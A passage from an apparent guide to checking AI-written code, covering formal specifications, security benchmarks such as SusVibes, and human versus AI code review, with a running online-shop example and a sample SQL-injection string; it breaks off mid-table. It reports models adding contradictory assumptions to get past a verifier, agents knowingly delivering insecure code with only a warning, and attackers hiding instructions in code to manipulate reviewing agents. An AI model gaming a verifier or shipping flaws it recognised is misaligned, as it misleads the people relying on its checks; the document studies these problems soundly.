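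The shop could easily end up with an unfaithful specification. Suppose the checkout page and the confirmation email each calculate the delivery fee. An agent could specify the checkout function perfectly and correctly prove that the new code meets the specification, but customers could still receive emails with the old fee because the specification doesn't cover the emails.

These audits cover one model, and the auditors were also language models, so they could have missed the same behaviour as the agent. The agent's own specifications failed more often when its patch was wrong (92%) than when it was right (51%). But correct patches still often came with poor specifications, so the audit result can't replace testing the patch.

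### Judging specifications instead of code

If generated code comes with a proof that it meets the specification, nobody has to read the code to check. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend that people review the specification instead of the code.

Reviewing specifications instead of code may not save much reading. In SWE-Proof's Nagini files, the specifications averaged 28.8 lines and the code averaged 21.1. Experts also make mistakes in specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark for verified code, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

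Someone who can't read Lean can still check a specification if the agent explains it in plain language and provides examples. For the delivery rule, the owner could ask:

1. Which sentences of my request have no counterpart in the specification? This is the best question for finding something like the forgotten email.
2. What is the laziest program that would meet it? For sorting, the answer would have been the empty list.
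3. Which inputs does the precondition exclude, and what happens if one arrives anyway?
4. Does it allow the right answer and forbid the wrong one in cases I know?

The bookkeeper's table of hidden tests already has cases for the last question. For €65 of goods and a €15 voucher, the specification should allow a fee of €0.00 and forbid €4.95. Someone can check this before the agent writes any code, and a programmer can automate the check so that the result doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Li and colleagues did something similar for specifications from 108 real software libraries. Each specification had to accept the original program's results, and the finished specifications rejected 98.6% of deliberately altered versions.

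Software can also help find specifications that contradict themselves. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, and this exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. This method can't find the more ordinary mistake of specifying something possible but unwanted.

### What a proof leaves to trust

Someone who accepts a proof still trusts several things that the proof doesn't establish. Together these make up the trusted base:

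1. The checker has to be correct. Lean's small kernel is an advantage here, and a second, independent checker reduces the risk further.
2. The compiler has to preserve what the proof established, because a proof is usually about source code and the computer runs a translation of it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that added a secret entrance to a login program and also added this behaviour to new versions of the compiler. The source code of both programs looked innocent.
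3. Assumptions about other code have to be true. Of the 500 issues in SWE-Proof, 150 needed an axiom in at least one of the three tools. A contradictory assumption is worse than an ordinary false one because anything follows from it, and Zhao and colleagues caught models adding such assumptions to get past the verifier.
4. The verified code has to match the code in use. SWE-Proof verifies a model of each fix and then runs a separate Python patch. Ma and colleagues tested the match extensively but didn't prove it.
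5. The specification has to match what people want.

A change in a definition can also make a specification look right when it isn't. Lwin gives an example that would affect `largest`. If an agent redefines `IsGreatest`, the term in Lean's library for the largest member of a set, to mean any member of the set, the statement to prove looks the same, but returning the first item would now satisfy it. A reviewer should therefore compare both the definitions and the final statement with a trusted copy.

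A proof still has value despite these limits, because tests also rely on a compiler and on someone's idea of the right answer, and they cover far fewer inputs. For the shop's delivery rule, though, a few good tests are enough. A proof is more worthwhile for code that has a stable, precise requirement and would do serious harm if it failed, such as the function that divides a refund between several payment cards without losing a cent.

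### Verification as a basis for trusting advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that to make very capable AI systems safe, people should require proofs that the systems meet human specifications. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. People could therefore use a proof from a system they don't understand or even trust.

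*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to systems that act in the physical world. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

Critics object that most real-world requirements can't be formalised. To prove that a cleaning method won't damage a kitchen, someone would need a formal description of limescale, vinegar and every surface the vinegar might touch. If the description left out marble, the proof could be valid even though the vinegar would ruin a marble worktop. The proof therefore depends on an accurate model of the world as well as a correct specification, and nobody can check that model by testing it in 100,000 kitchens.

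SWE-Proof gives a rough idea of how much of software formal specifications can cover. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and 22 of them (8%) had no workable specification in any of the three tools. Sixteen of these only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things such as how to call a function, so there was no difference in computed values for a specification to describe. Every task came with an accepted fix and a set of tests, from which an agent could work out what people had wanted, so the low failure rate is less encouraging for requests that come with neither, such as one for a checkout page that customers find easy to use.

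Supporters can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to capture everything people want. Rules such as "the agent never writes to the customer database" or "no refund is larger than the payment" are narrow enough to formalise, and they would prevent some very expensive failures. This is a good argument for proving particular limits on a system, but a weaker one for trusting the system in general, because a system that obeys every proved rule can still cause harm that nobody thought to forbid. Better provers won't remove that problem. Removing it would take people or models that can write faithful specifications much more reliably than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and can do so for tasks where nobody has already worked out the answer.

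## Checking generated code for security flaws

Few specifications list everything a program must not do, and attackers look for whatever the list leaves out. Ordinary tests rarely help, because they check that the program works when used as intended, so an unsafe program can pass all of them.

Suppose the online shop asks for a page where customers enter their email address to see their orders. The agent writes this function:

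```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The part after `WHERE` limits the results to one address, and a test with any ordinary address will pass. But the function pastes whatever the visitor types into the database command. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the address early, and the rest becomes a second condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of database commands.

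The corrected version uses a placeholder:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The database now receives the command and the address separately, so it treats anything the visitor types as an address to look for. Both versions return the same orders for ordinary addresses.

The corrected version still has a serious flaw. Anyone who knows Ana's email address can see Ana's orders, because the code doesn't check who is asking. Customers should have to log in, and the function should use the address from their account. As with the vouchers, the request didn't include this requirement.

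### How much working code is insecure

Kraishan cites a laboratory study of Copilot, Pearce and colleagues' *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), which found vulnerabilities in 40% of the tool's answers. Perry and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023) found that developers with an assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident in its security, a result that Jha and colleagues still cite. Both studies tested tools that are now obsolete, but developers may still overestimate the security of code they write with an assistant. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a newer study in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without Copilot. The assistant didn't significantly improve their secure use of programming interfaces, and many didn't notice that their solutions were still insecure.

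Researchers have since moved on to testing agents that edit whole projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this called SusVibes. Vibe coding means describing the goal to an agent and accepting its code with little review. Each of the 186 tasks is based on a feature from a real Python project. A programmer first wrote the feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write a request for it that didn't mention security. The agents under test then had to write the feature again.

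The project's ordinary tests checked whether the new code worked. Tests that came with the original fix checked whether it was secure by running it and testing for the known weakness. People rewrote any of these security tests that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution. A failed security test shows that the weakness is back, but not that an attacker could reach it in a live system.

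Zhao and colleagues combined three agent programs with four models. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) later applied an extended version with 200 tasks to newer models. These are some of the results from both:

| Source | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
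| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Endor Labs | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

Zhao and colleagues claim that more than 70% of the working solutions were vulnerable, and their data support this. The rate is 76% when all 12 combinations are pooled. The rates for individual combinations range from 59% to 86%, and nine of the 12 are above 70%.

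One of the insecure solutions was a password check for Django, a web framework. The secure version does a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version accepted and rejected the right logins, but it returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could use the difference in response times to work out which usernames exist.

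The researchers chose only tasks where the human programmer's first version was insecure, so the 76% doesn't predict results for ordinary work.

Newer agents produce working code more often, and the best also produce secure code more often. But about 72% of the working code from Cursor with GPT-5.5 was still insecure, so passing the ordinary tests is hardly better evidence that code is secure than it was before. Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents, puts the uncertainty in its *Agent Security League* scores at two to three percentage points, which makes the order of the top few agents doubtful. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar best result on a separate benchmark, where the top agent's code was both correct and secure in 23.8% of tasks.

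Veracode (2026), which sells code-scanning tools, reports much higher figures. In October, the 18 models it tested wrote secure code in 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73%. But Veracode tests for only four kinds of flaw, and its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026) makes clear that the near-perfect scores for everything else mean only that the code compiles. GPT-5.5 scored 68% in Veracode's summer tests but no more than 24.0% in Endor Labs'.

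The results for each kind of flaw are more useful. Models avoided SQL injection in 84% of the relevant tasks, so the shop probably wouldn't get the first version of `find_orders`. They avoided cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser, in only 18% of the relevant tasks. They avoided log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, in 13%.

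Veracode attributes most of its six-point gain in the average pass rate to cross-site scripting. However, Wysopal gives the summer pass rate for that flaw as 15% in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*. If the four kinds of flaw count equally, a rise from 15% to 18% adds less than one point to the average. This discrepancy may arise because the rates by flaw include older models, or because much of the gain comes from testing a different set of models.

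### Flaws in whole applications

Benchmarks test one feature at a time, whereas Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications written almost entirely by AI agents, mainly Claude Code and the app builder Lovable. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers removed duplicates, had an agent run harmless tests on the live sites, and checked the remaining candidates by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about one for every nine original reports, so auditing code with AI is likely to involve a lot of sorting.

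Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The most common was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications and is the flaw that remains in the corrected `find_orders`. More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the request hadn't mentioned.

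In one application, the agent left a note in the login code to add password checks later. Nobody added them, and the live site let people log in with only an email address.

The study has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. Its sample also came from a collection in which the median project took about eight days from first commit to last. The 91% therefore describes software that people built quickly and probably reviewed little, and it would be a poor estimate for a team that reviews every pull request.

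### Asking for secure code

The agents in SusVibes already had a general reminder about security, so their low scores reflect any benefit from it. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. When the agent first had to name the likely weaknesses, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the prompt named the actual weakness, 15.1% of tasks had working and secure code, and 55.4% had working code. Each prompt produced only five or six more working and secure solutions across the 186 tasks.

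Deng and colleagues had more success with newer models. They recreated the code as it was just before each of 70 vulnerabilities appeared, then asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. This is how often the original flaw came back:

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
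| Same, plus a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Same, plus a request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Short request, stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Detailed technical request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code takes almost no effort, so the shop should do it. The detailed request may have done badly because the agent followed it too literally. But the researchers checked only whether the original flaw came back, so the new code may contain other flaws.

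In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. People who accept code without reading the agent's messages will miss these warnings.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) tracks published vulnerabilities that began in AI-written code. It lists 78 of them between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, of which 43 are high or critical. The project's method, which Vibe Security Radar (2026) describes, works backwards from the repair:

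1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use the repository's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines.
3. Look for an AI tool's signature in that commit, such as a line that names Claude Code as co-author.
4. Have a language model judge whether the commit really caused the vulnerability.

The count is probably much too low. Of the 46,831 advisories that the project scanned, only 24% came with a fix to trace. The third step also misses any AI-written code without a signature, and signatures are rare. *LLMVul* (2026) found AI markers in just 2.2% of 321,000 commits. The project could also overcount in some cases, because the second step can attribute a flaw to a commit that only reformatted the faulty lines, a weakness that *Between the Commits* (2026) points out.

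*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the monthly count of these vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise may only mean that there was more AI-written code, or that more of it carried a signature identifying it as AI-written. Like New Relic's survey, the count doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that some flaws reach published software.

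### Why public code looks safer

Kraishan searched agents' pull requests and found security smells in only 2.9% of them, while about three quarters of the working solutions in SusVibes were insecure, but these figures don't necessarily conflict.

SusVibes contains only risky tasks, whereas many pull requests change a label or page layout, which gives the agent little chance to create a vulnerability. SusVibes also runs tests for a particular weakness, while Kraishan matched patterns in the code's text, which would never reveal a missing login check. SusVibes evaluates the agent's first answer, but developers can correct code before they propose or merge it.

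Suppose 40 of an agent's 1,000 changes involve a security decision, and the agent gets 30 of them wrong. Developers correct 10 of those before merging, and a pattern search finds 5 of the remaining 20. The measured flaw rate is then 5 in 1,000 changes, or 0.5%, although the agent got 75% of the security decisions wrong.

Other scans of public code also give low rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one by Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 files attributed to AI and found a detectable weakness in 12.1%. The public rates are a reasonable guide for a change to the shop's product pages, but the benchmark rates are more accurate for a login page or a refund.

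### Which checks to run, and in what order

The first three checks are quick enough to run automatically on every pull request. The others take more thought, and the last can only be done once the software is ready to publish.

1. Static analysis searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. Tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL can follow a visitor's input through a program, and they would probably flag the first version of `find_orders`. They would probably accept the second, because nothing in the code shows that Ana's orders are private.
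2. Secret scanning looks for passwords and access keys in the code. It misses unusual formats and sensitive data of other kinds. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the user had committed database backups with people's names and email addresses to a public repository. If the shop finds a leaked key, it has to replace it, because deleting the line leaves the key in the repository's history.
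3. Dependency checks compare the program's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities. They miss flaws that nobody has published yet, and they may miss a new malicious package under an invented name.
4. Attack-style tests try to misuse a copy of the program. BaxBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues describe, does this with attacks that experts designed. Such tests miss any attack that nobody thought to try.
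5. For the access rules, someone lists who may see or change each kind of data, then checks that the server enforces every rule everywhere. Deng and colleagues describe an application where the agent protected a new group of functions with a key but left 11 older ones open. This check misses any rule that isn't on the list.
6. The packaging and deployment settings decide what the public can reach. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. As Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, explains, the program itself had no faulty line, but a packaging rule had failed to exclude a debugging file. Listing the files in the final package would have revealed it, and for npm packages `npm pack --dry-run` does this. Someone should also look for default passwords and databases that are open to the public. This check misses any setting that someone changes after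 the release.

Xie also built a tool for the last step, and it correctly passed or blocked all eight test projects. But Xie had made the projects and planted the flaws, so the tool will probably miss more flaws in real software.

For the order page, the attack-style tests can be very short:

| Visitor | Asks for | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, logged in | Ana's orders | Shown |
| Ben, logged in | Ana's orders | Refused |
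| Someone not logged in | Ana's orders | Refused |
| Ben, logged in | Orders for `x' OR '1'='1` | Refused, or no orders |

The first version of `find_orders` fails the second, third and fourth tests. The corrected query passes the fourth but still fails the second and third. The shop's owner could have written those two tests without knowing any SQL, because they depend only on who should see whose orders.

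## Reviewing generated code, by people and by other models

The four tests for the order page catch only the kinds of misuse that somebody wrote down. A reviewer who reads the change can also object to a problem nobody listed, such as a page that displays full card numbers. Reviewers can do this because nobody tells them exactly what to look for, which also makes it hard to know how much they miss.

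### What review was for before agents

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described inspections at IBM with separate stages for planning, preparation, inspection and rework. Most teams now review pull requests, which is a lighter process. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on these reviews, according to research cited in Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* (2026).

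Reviewers were never very good at finding serious defects. In a study at Microsoft cited by Monperrus, Bacchelli and Bird found that most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about the author's intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, titled a paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by which they meant deep errors of logic. As Monperrus reports them, neither finding includes the share of wrong changes that reviewers stop, which is the value of c needed for the online shop.

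Teams also review code so that they don't depend on the author alone to understand a change, and to record who accepted it. In regulated software, a named person may have to take legal responsibility for accepting the change.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company as AI tools took over most of its coding. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

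The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. This is smaller than the overall increase because it excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month.

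The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review, which includes a written comment from a person, fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

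The number of pull requests also matters here. For every 100 in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, which gives roughly these counts:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and approvals without comment almost tripled.

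Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-authored code more casually than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. They drew about 9% more human comments after the target was set, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The fall in human review was partly deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

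Written comments are a crude measure of careful review, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may approve without commenting, and even a comment of "nice" counts as substantive. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

Public projects may be moving towards more human review of agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that the share merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14%, the rate for pull requests written by people, by early 2026. However, whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer. *Habituation at the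 Gate*, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

### Why steady merge and revert rates don't settle the question

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed at the company. The merge rate dropped from 91% to 85%, which they treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. After an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within 14 days than to open a new feature there.

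The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If they stop reading closely, wrong changes merge as easily as right ones and the rate stays high.

Reverts are better evidence, but their number can rise even as their share of pull requests falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by 40% while pull requests per developer rose by 80%, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth.

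A team reverts only the bad changes it notices, so the revert rate can stay steady while quality falls. Suppose 4% of merged changes are bad and the team notices and reverts three quarters of them, which gives a revert rate of 3%. If reviewers then read less, the share of bad changes might rise to 6% while the team notices only half of them, and the revert rate would still be 3%.

More worryingly, developers' bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6 times, faster than their pull requests overall. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they don't rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

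### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that human review should no longer be mandatory for most changes, for three reasons. Agents can do everything reviewers do, at lower cost. Human review of agents' code gives little assurance, because tired reviewers approve anything that looks right and passes its tests. And reviewers can't keep up with agents, so the queue of unreviewed changes grows until it holds up every release.

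In his proposal, an independent agent would review each change, and a person would step in if the agent was uncertain or the change was risky enough. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

The records of He and colleagues support part of this argument. Reviewers at that company couldn't keep up, and approval without comment became more than twice as common as substantive review. Requiring approval is a poor safeguard if the reviewer has no time to read the change.

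But Monperrus reports no new experiment, and his evidence for agents' abilities is indirect. He relies heavily on their success in SWE-bench, where agents write fixes instead of judging other people's, and where weak tests accept some wrong fixes. Lu and colleagues' experiment is closer to a test of reviewing, and in it GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites rejected most of the wrong patches but also about half of the correct ones. On the other hand, some of the review studies Monperrus cites are from 2022 and 2023, so they probably understate what current models can do.

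His last exception is also hard to apply. The shop's voucher rule was such a requirement, but nobody knew the request had left it out, so nobody would have sent the change to a person for that reason.

Monperrus concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. He recommends specialised models for security review and several independent agents that must agree on each approval. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in submitted code to manipulate the reviewing agent, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

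Sharing knowledge is harder to delegate to an agent. An agent can explain every change in writing, as Monperrus suggests, but the team understands the code only if somebody reads and questions the explanations. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and would need something like pair programming to replace them.

His argument justifies dropping mandatory human review for some routine changes, as long as the team measures what its automated reviewer misses, but it doesn't justify dropping review by default for everything outside a short list of exceptions.

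### What people and models find

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation was about a specific block of changed code. AI agents started 155,397 of the conversations, and people started the rest.

More than 95% of the agents' opening comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. About half of people's comments suggested improvements. People also asked for clarification and shared knowledge about the project, which agents rarely did. Requests for clarification made up 31% of people's comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. Another 4% to 6% shared project knowledge, such as where to find an existing configuration file to copy.

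For the delivery rule, asking a question like "Is that before or after vouchers?" would have helped more than any improvement to the code.

Reviewers can also propose replacement code that the author can accept directly. Authors adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and only 16.6% of agents'. But agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. For defects alone, agents contributed far more:

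| Suggestions about defects | Made | Adopted | Approximate number adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 616 | 53.7% | 330 |
| AI agents | 33,019 | 16.7% | 5,500 |

The table counts only suggestions with replacement code, and people often describe a fault in words, so it doesn't show that agents find 17 times as many defects. Another limitation is that a language model sorted the comments into categories, although its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample. Still, agents clearly contributed many fixes that authors considered worth making.

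Authors also had to deal with about five times as many suggestions about defects that they didn't adopt. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the agents' unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. About 29% were incorrect or would have broken the code, and 16% were unnecessary. For another 24%, somebody fixed the problem differently, so the agent's comment may still have been useful.

The researchers measured 111 properties of the code before and after each of 8,985 adopted suggestions. For nine properties, the change differed significantly between people's suggestions and agents'. One was cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of separate paths through a piece of code and rises with every added `if`. A file's total complexity fell by an average of 0.063 after a person's suggestion and rose by an average of 0.044 after an agent's. Agents' suggestions added about one line of code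 for every four adopted, compared with about one for every eleven from people.

These differences are small, and they don't show that agents made the code worse. For example, adding a missing check for a negative voucher would improve the delivery function while making it longer and more complex. Zhong and colleagues didn't measure whether the code had fewer defects afterwards.

### Why polished code gets less scrutiny

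Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers say about code review to find out why it changes when agents write the code. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, removed irrelevant ones and took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Language models labelled the claims in each document and attached supporting quotations. Working mostly by hand, the researchers used these labels and quotations to build a theory of how 26 factors affect one another.

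One of these factors is surface plausibility, meaning that generated code looks clean and professional whether or not it is right. Reviewers often treat untidy code as a warning that the author was careless, but a model can write tidy code around a faulty idea. This line has the same error as the faulty delivery function:

```python
qualifies_for_free_delivery = goods >= 5000 and voucher == 0
```

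The name is clear, so a hurried reviewer may assume the condition after it is right. The reviewer would have to work out the result for an €80 order with a €10 voucher to see that the condition is wrong.

Programmers also complain that they can't tell why an agent wrote code a particular way. They could ask a colleague to explain, but an agent's explanation may not reflect any reason behind the code. If they approve the change anyway, the team builds up comprehension debt, which is code that nobody properly understands. This makes later repairs slower and later reviews less reliable, because reviewers know less about the code around each new change.

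Agarwal and colleagues present these as claims to test. Their sources include companies with products to sell, and language models may have written some of the documents. The evidence from He and colleagues fits the workload explanation better than the polish one. If polish were the main problem, reviewers should have commented less on AI-authored changes than on others, but they commented slightly more. Some of those comments may have been questions about what the code was for. A team could test the effect of polish directly by giving reviewers the same defect in tidy and untidy code.

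### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose that, of 100 wrong changes, a human reviewer misses 40 and an AI reviewer misses 50. If their errors are independent, the AI reviewer also misses half of the 40 that the person missed, so 20 go undetected. If the AI reviewer misses every change that the person misses, all 40 go undetected.

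| Overlap between their errors | Missed by the person | Of those, caught by the AI reviewer | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Independent | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Partial | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Complete | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The AI reviewer catches 50 of the 100 changes in every row, so its overall catch rate can't show how much it adds. The shop needs to know what share of the person's missed errors the AI catches.

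Reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate, because some errors are harder to see than others. Knight and Leveson found a similar overlap in programmers' errors in 1986. They had 27 people at two universities write the same missile-defence program independently, then ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

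In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems and 23 models, writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. In the main test of a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

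Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions used the more familiar circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may be enough. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also contains them. A program that used only the first circle would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 8.

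Even so, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. One program had caused more than half of all the failures, so much of this gain came from outvoting it. If two of the three programs share the circle mistake, the majority answer is wrong too.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict, and 71.8% did so on boundary cases. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference to the overlap in failures.

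Using different models helped more. In groups of five programs from a mix of models, a majority vote achieved 44% of the benefit it would have had if errors were independent, compared with 24% in groups from a single model. Most of the models were small or old, so current ones may share more or fewer errors.

Both experiments support using a different model as reviewer only indirectly, because they measured errors in writing code, and a model may well notice an error in someone else's code that it would have made itself. Different models can also make the same mistake, as they did with some of the invented package names in Churilov's study. Many agents currently review their own work. In Zhong and colleagues' data, an AI agent reviewed agents' code in 928 conversations, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code.

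Having a different model review the code can't remove errors that come from information both models share, such as the shop's original request, which didn't mention vouchers. The bookkeeper was better placed to catch the voucher error because they had information that wasn't in the request.

### A review procedure for the shop

1. **Keep each change small.** Each pull request should do one thing that a person can understand in one sitting. A change of several hundred lines is too much to ask of a colleague with a quarter of an hour. The agent should split such work into steps that each make sense and pass the tests on their own. Somebody still has to check that the steps work together, because a fault may only appear once they are combined.

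2. **Attach the evidence.** The pull request should include the original request, the test results and a worked example. It should also list any old tests that the agent changed and any assumptions it made. A note such as "I applied the €50 minimum before vouchers" would have given the owner a chance to object. The test results should come from the shop's own system, since an agent's summary may be wrong.

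3. **Route by risk.** The shop should decide which changes need which review before the agent starts work. The rule can depend on which files the change affects, but not on the agent's own view of how risky it is. The delivery rule took only a few lines, yet it changed what every customer paid.

4. **Use a different model as the AI reviewer.** It should see the request and the code, but not the author's explanation of why the code is right, at least until it has made its own comments. The human reviewer should also form an opinion before reading the AI review, because a person who starts from the AI's list may look only where the AI looked. If outsiders can submit code, the AI reviewer shouldn't be able to approve a change alone.

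Suppose the shop has 40 changes a month and ten hours for human review. Dividing the time equally would give every change 15 minutes, including a new refund function. Routing by risk could divide it like this:

| Kind of change | Number | Human review | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and pictures on product pages | 25 | 5 chosen at random, 12 minutes each | 1 hour |
| Ordinary features | 12 | All, 20 minutes each | 4 hours |
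| Prices, refunds, logins and customer data | 3 | All, 100 minutes each | 5 hours |

All 40 changes would still get automatic tests and an AI review. The random sample of five shows whether the shop was right to treat changes to product pages as low-risk. If reviewers find a serious fault in the sample, the shop should check more of these changes, even if that slows other work. For the three high-risk changes, the reviewer should know that part of the code, and the owner or bookkeeper should check the business rule.

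If the shop's changes double to 80 a month, it has to find more time for review or release some of them later. Otherwise its reviewers will probably start approving changes without comment, as reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Measuring reviewers with planted defects

The fifth step is to plant faults and measure how many the reviewers catch, as for any other check. If the human and AI reviewers judge the same changes separately, the results also show how much their errors overlap.

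Most of the faults should resemble ones that have reached customers, such as a forgotten voucher rule or a missing login check. A set of mostly swapped symbols would make both reviewers look too good. The shop should mix in sound changes, so that a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything. Reviewers should know that tests like this happen, but not which changes are part of one. One person should keep the list of faults and make sure none of them can reach the live site.

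Suppose the shop plants 40 faults, with these results:

| | AI reviewer caught it | AI reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
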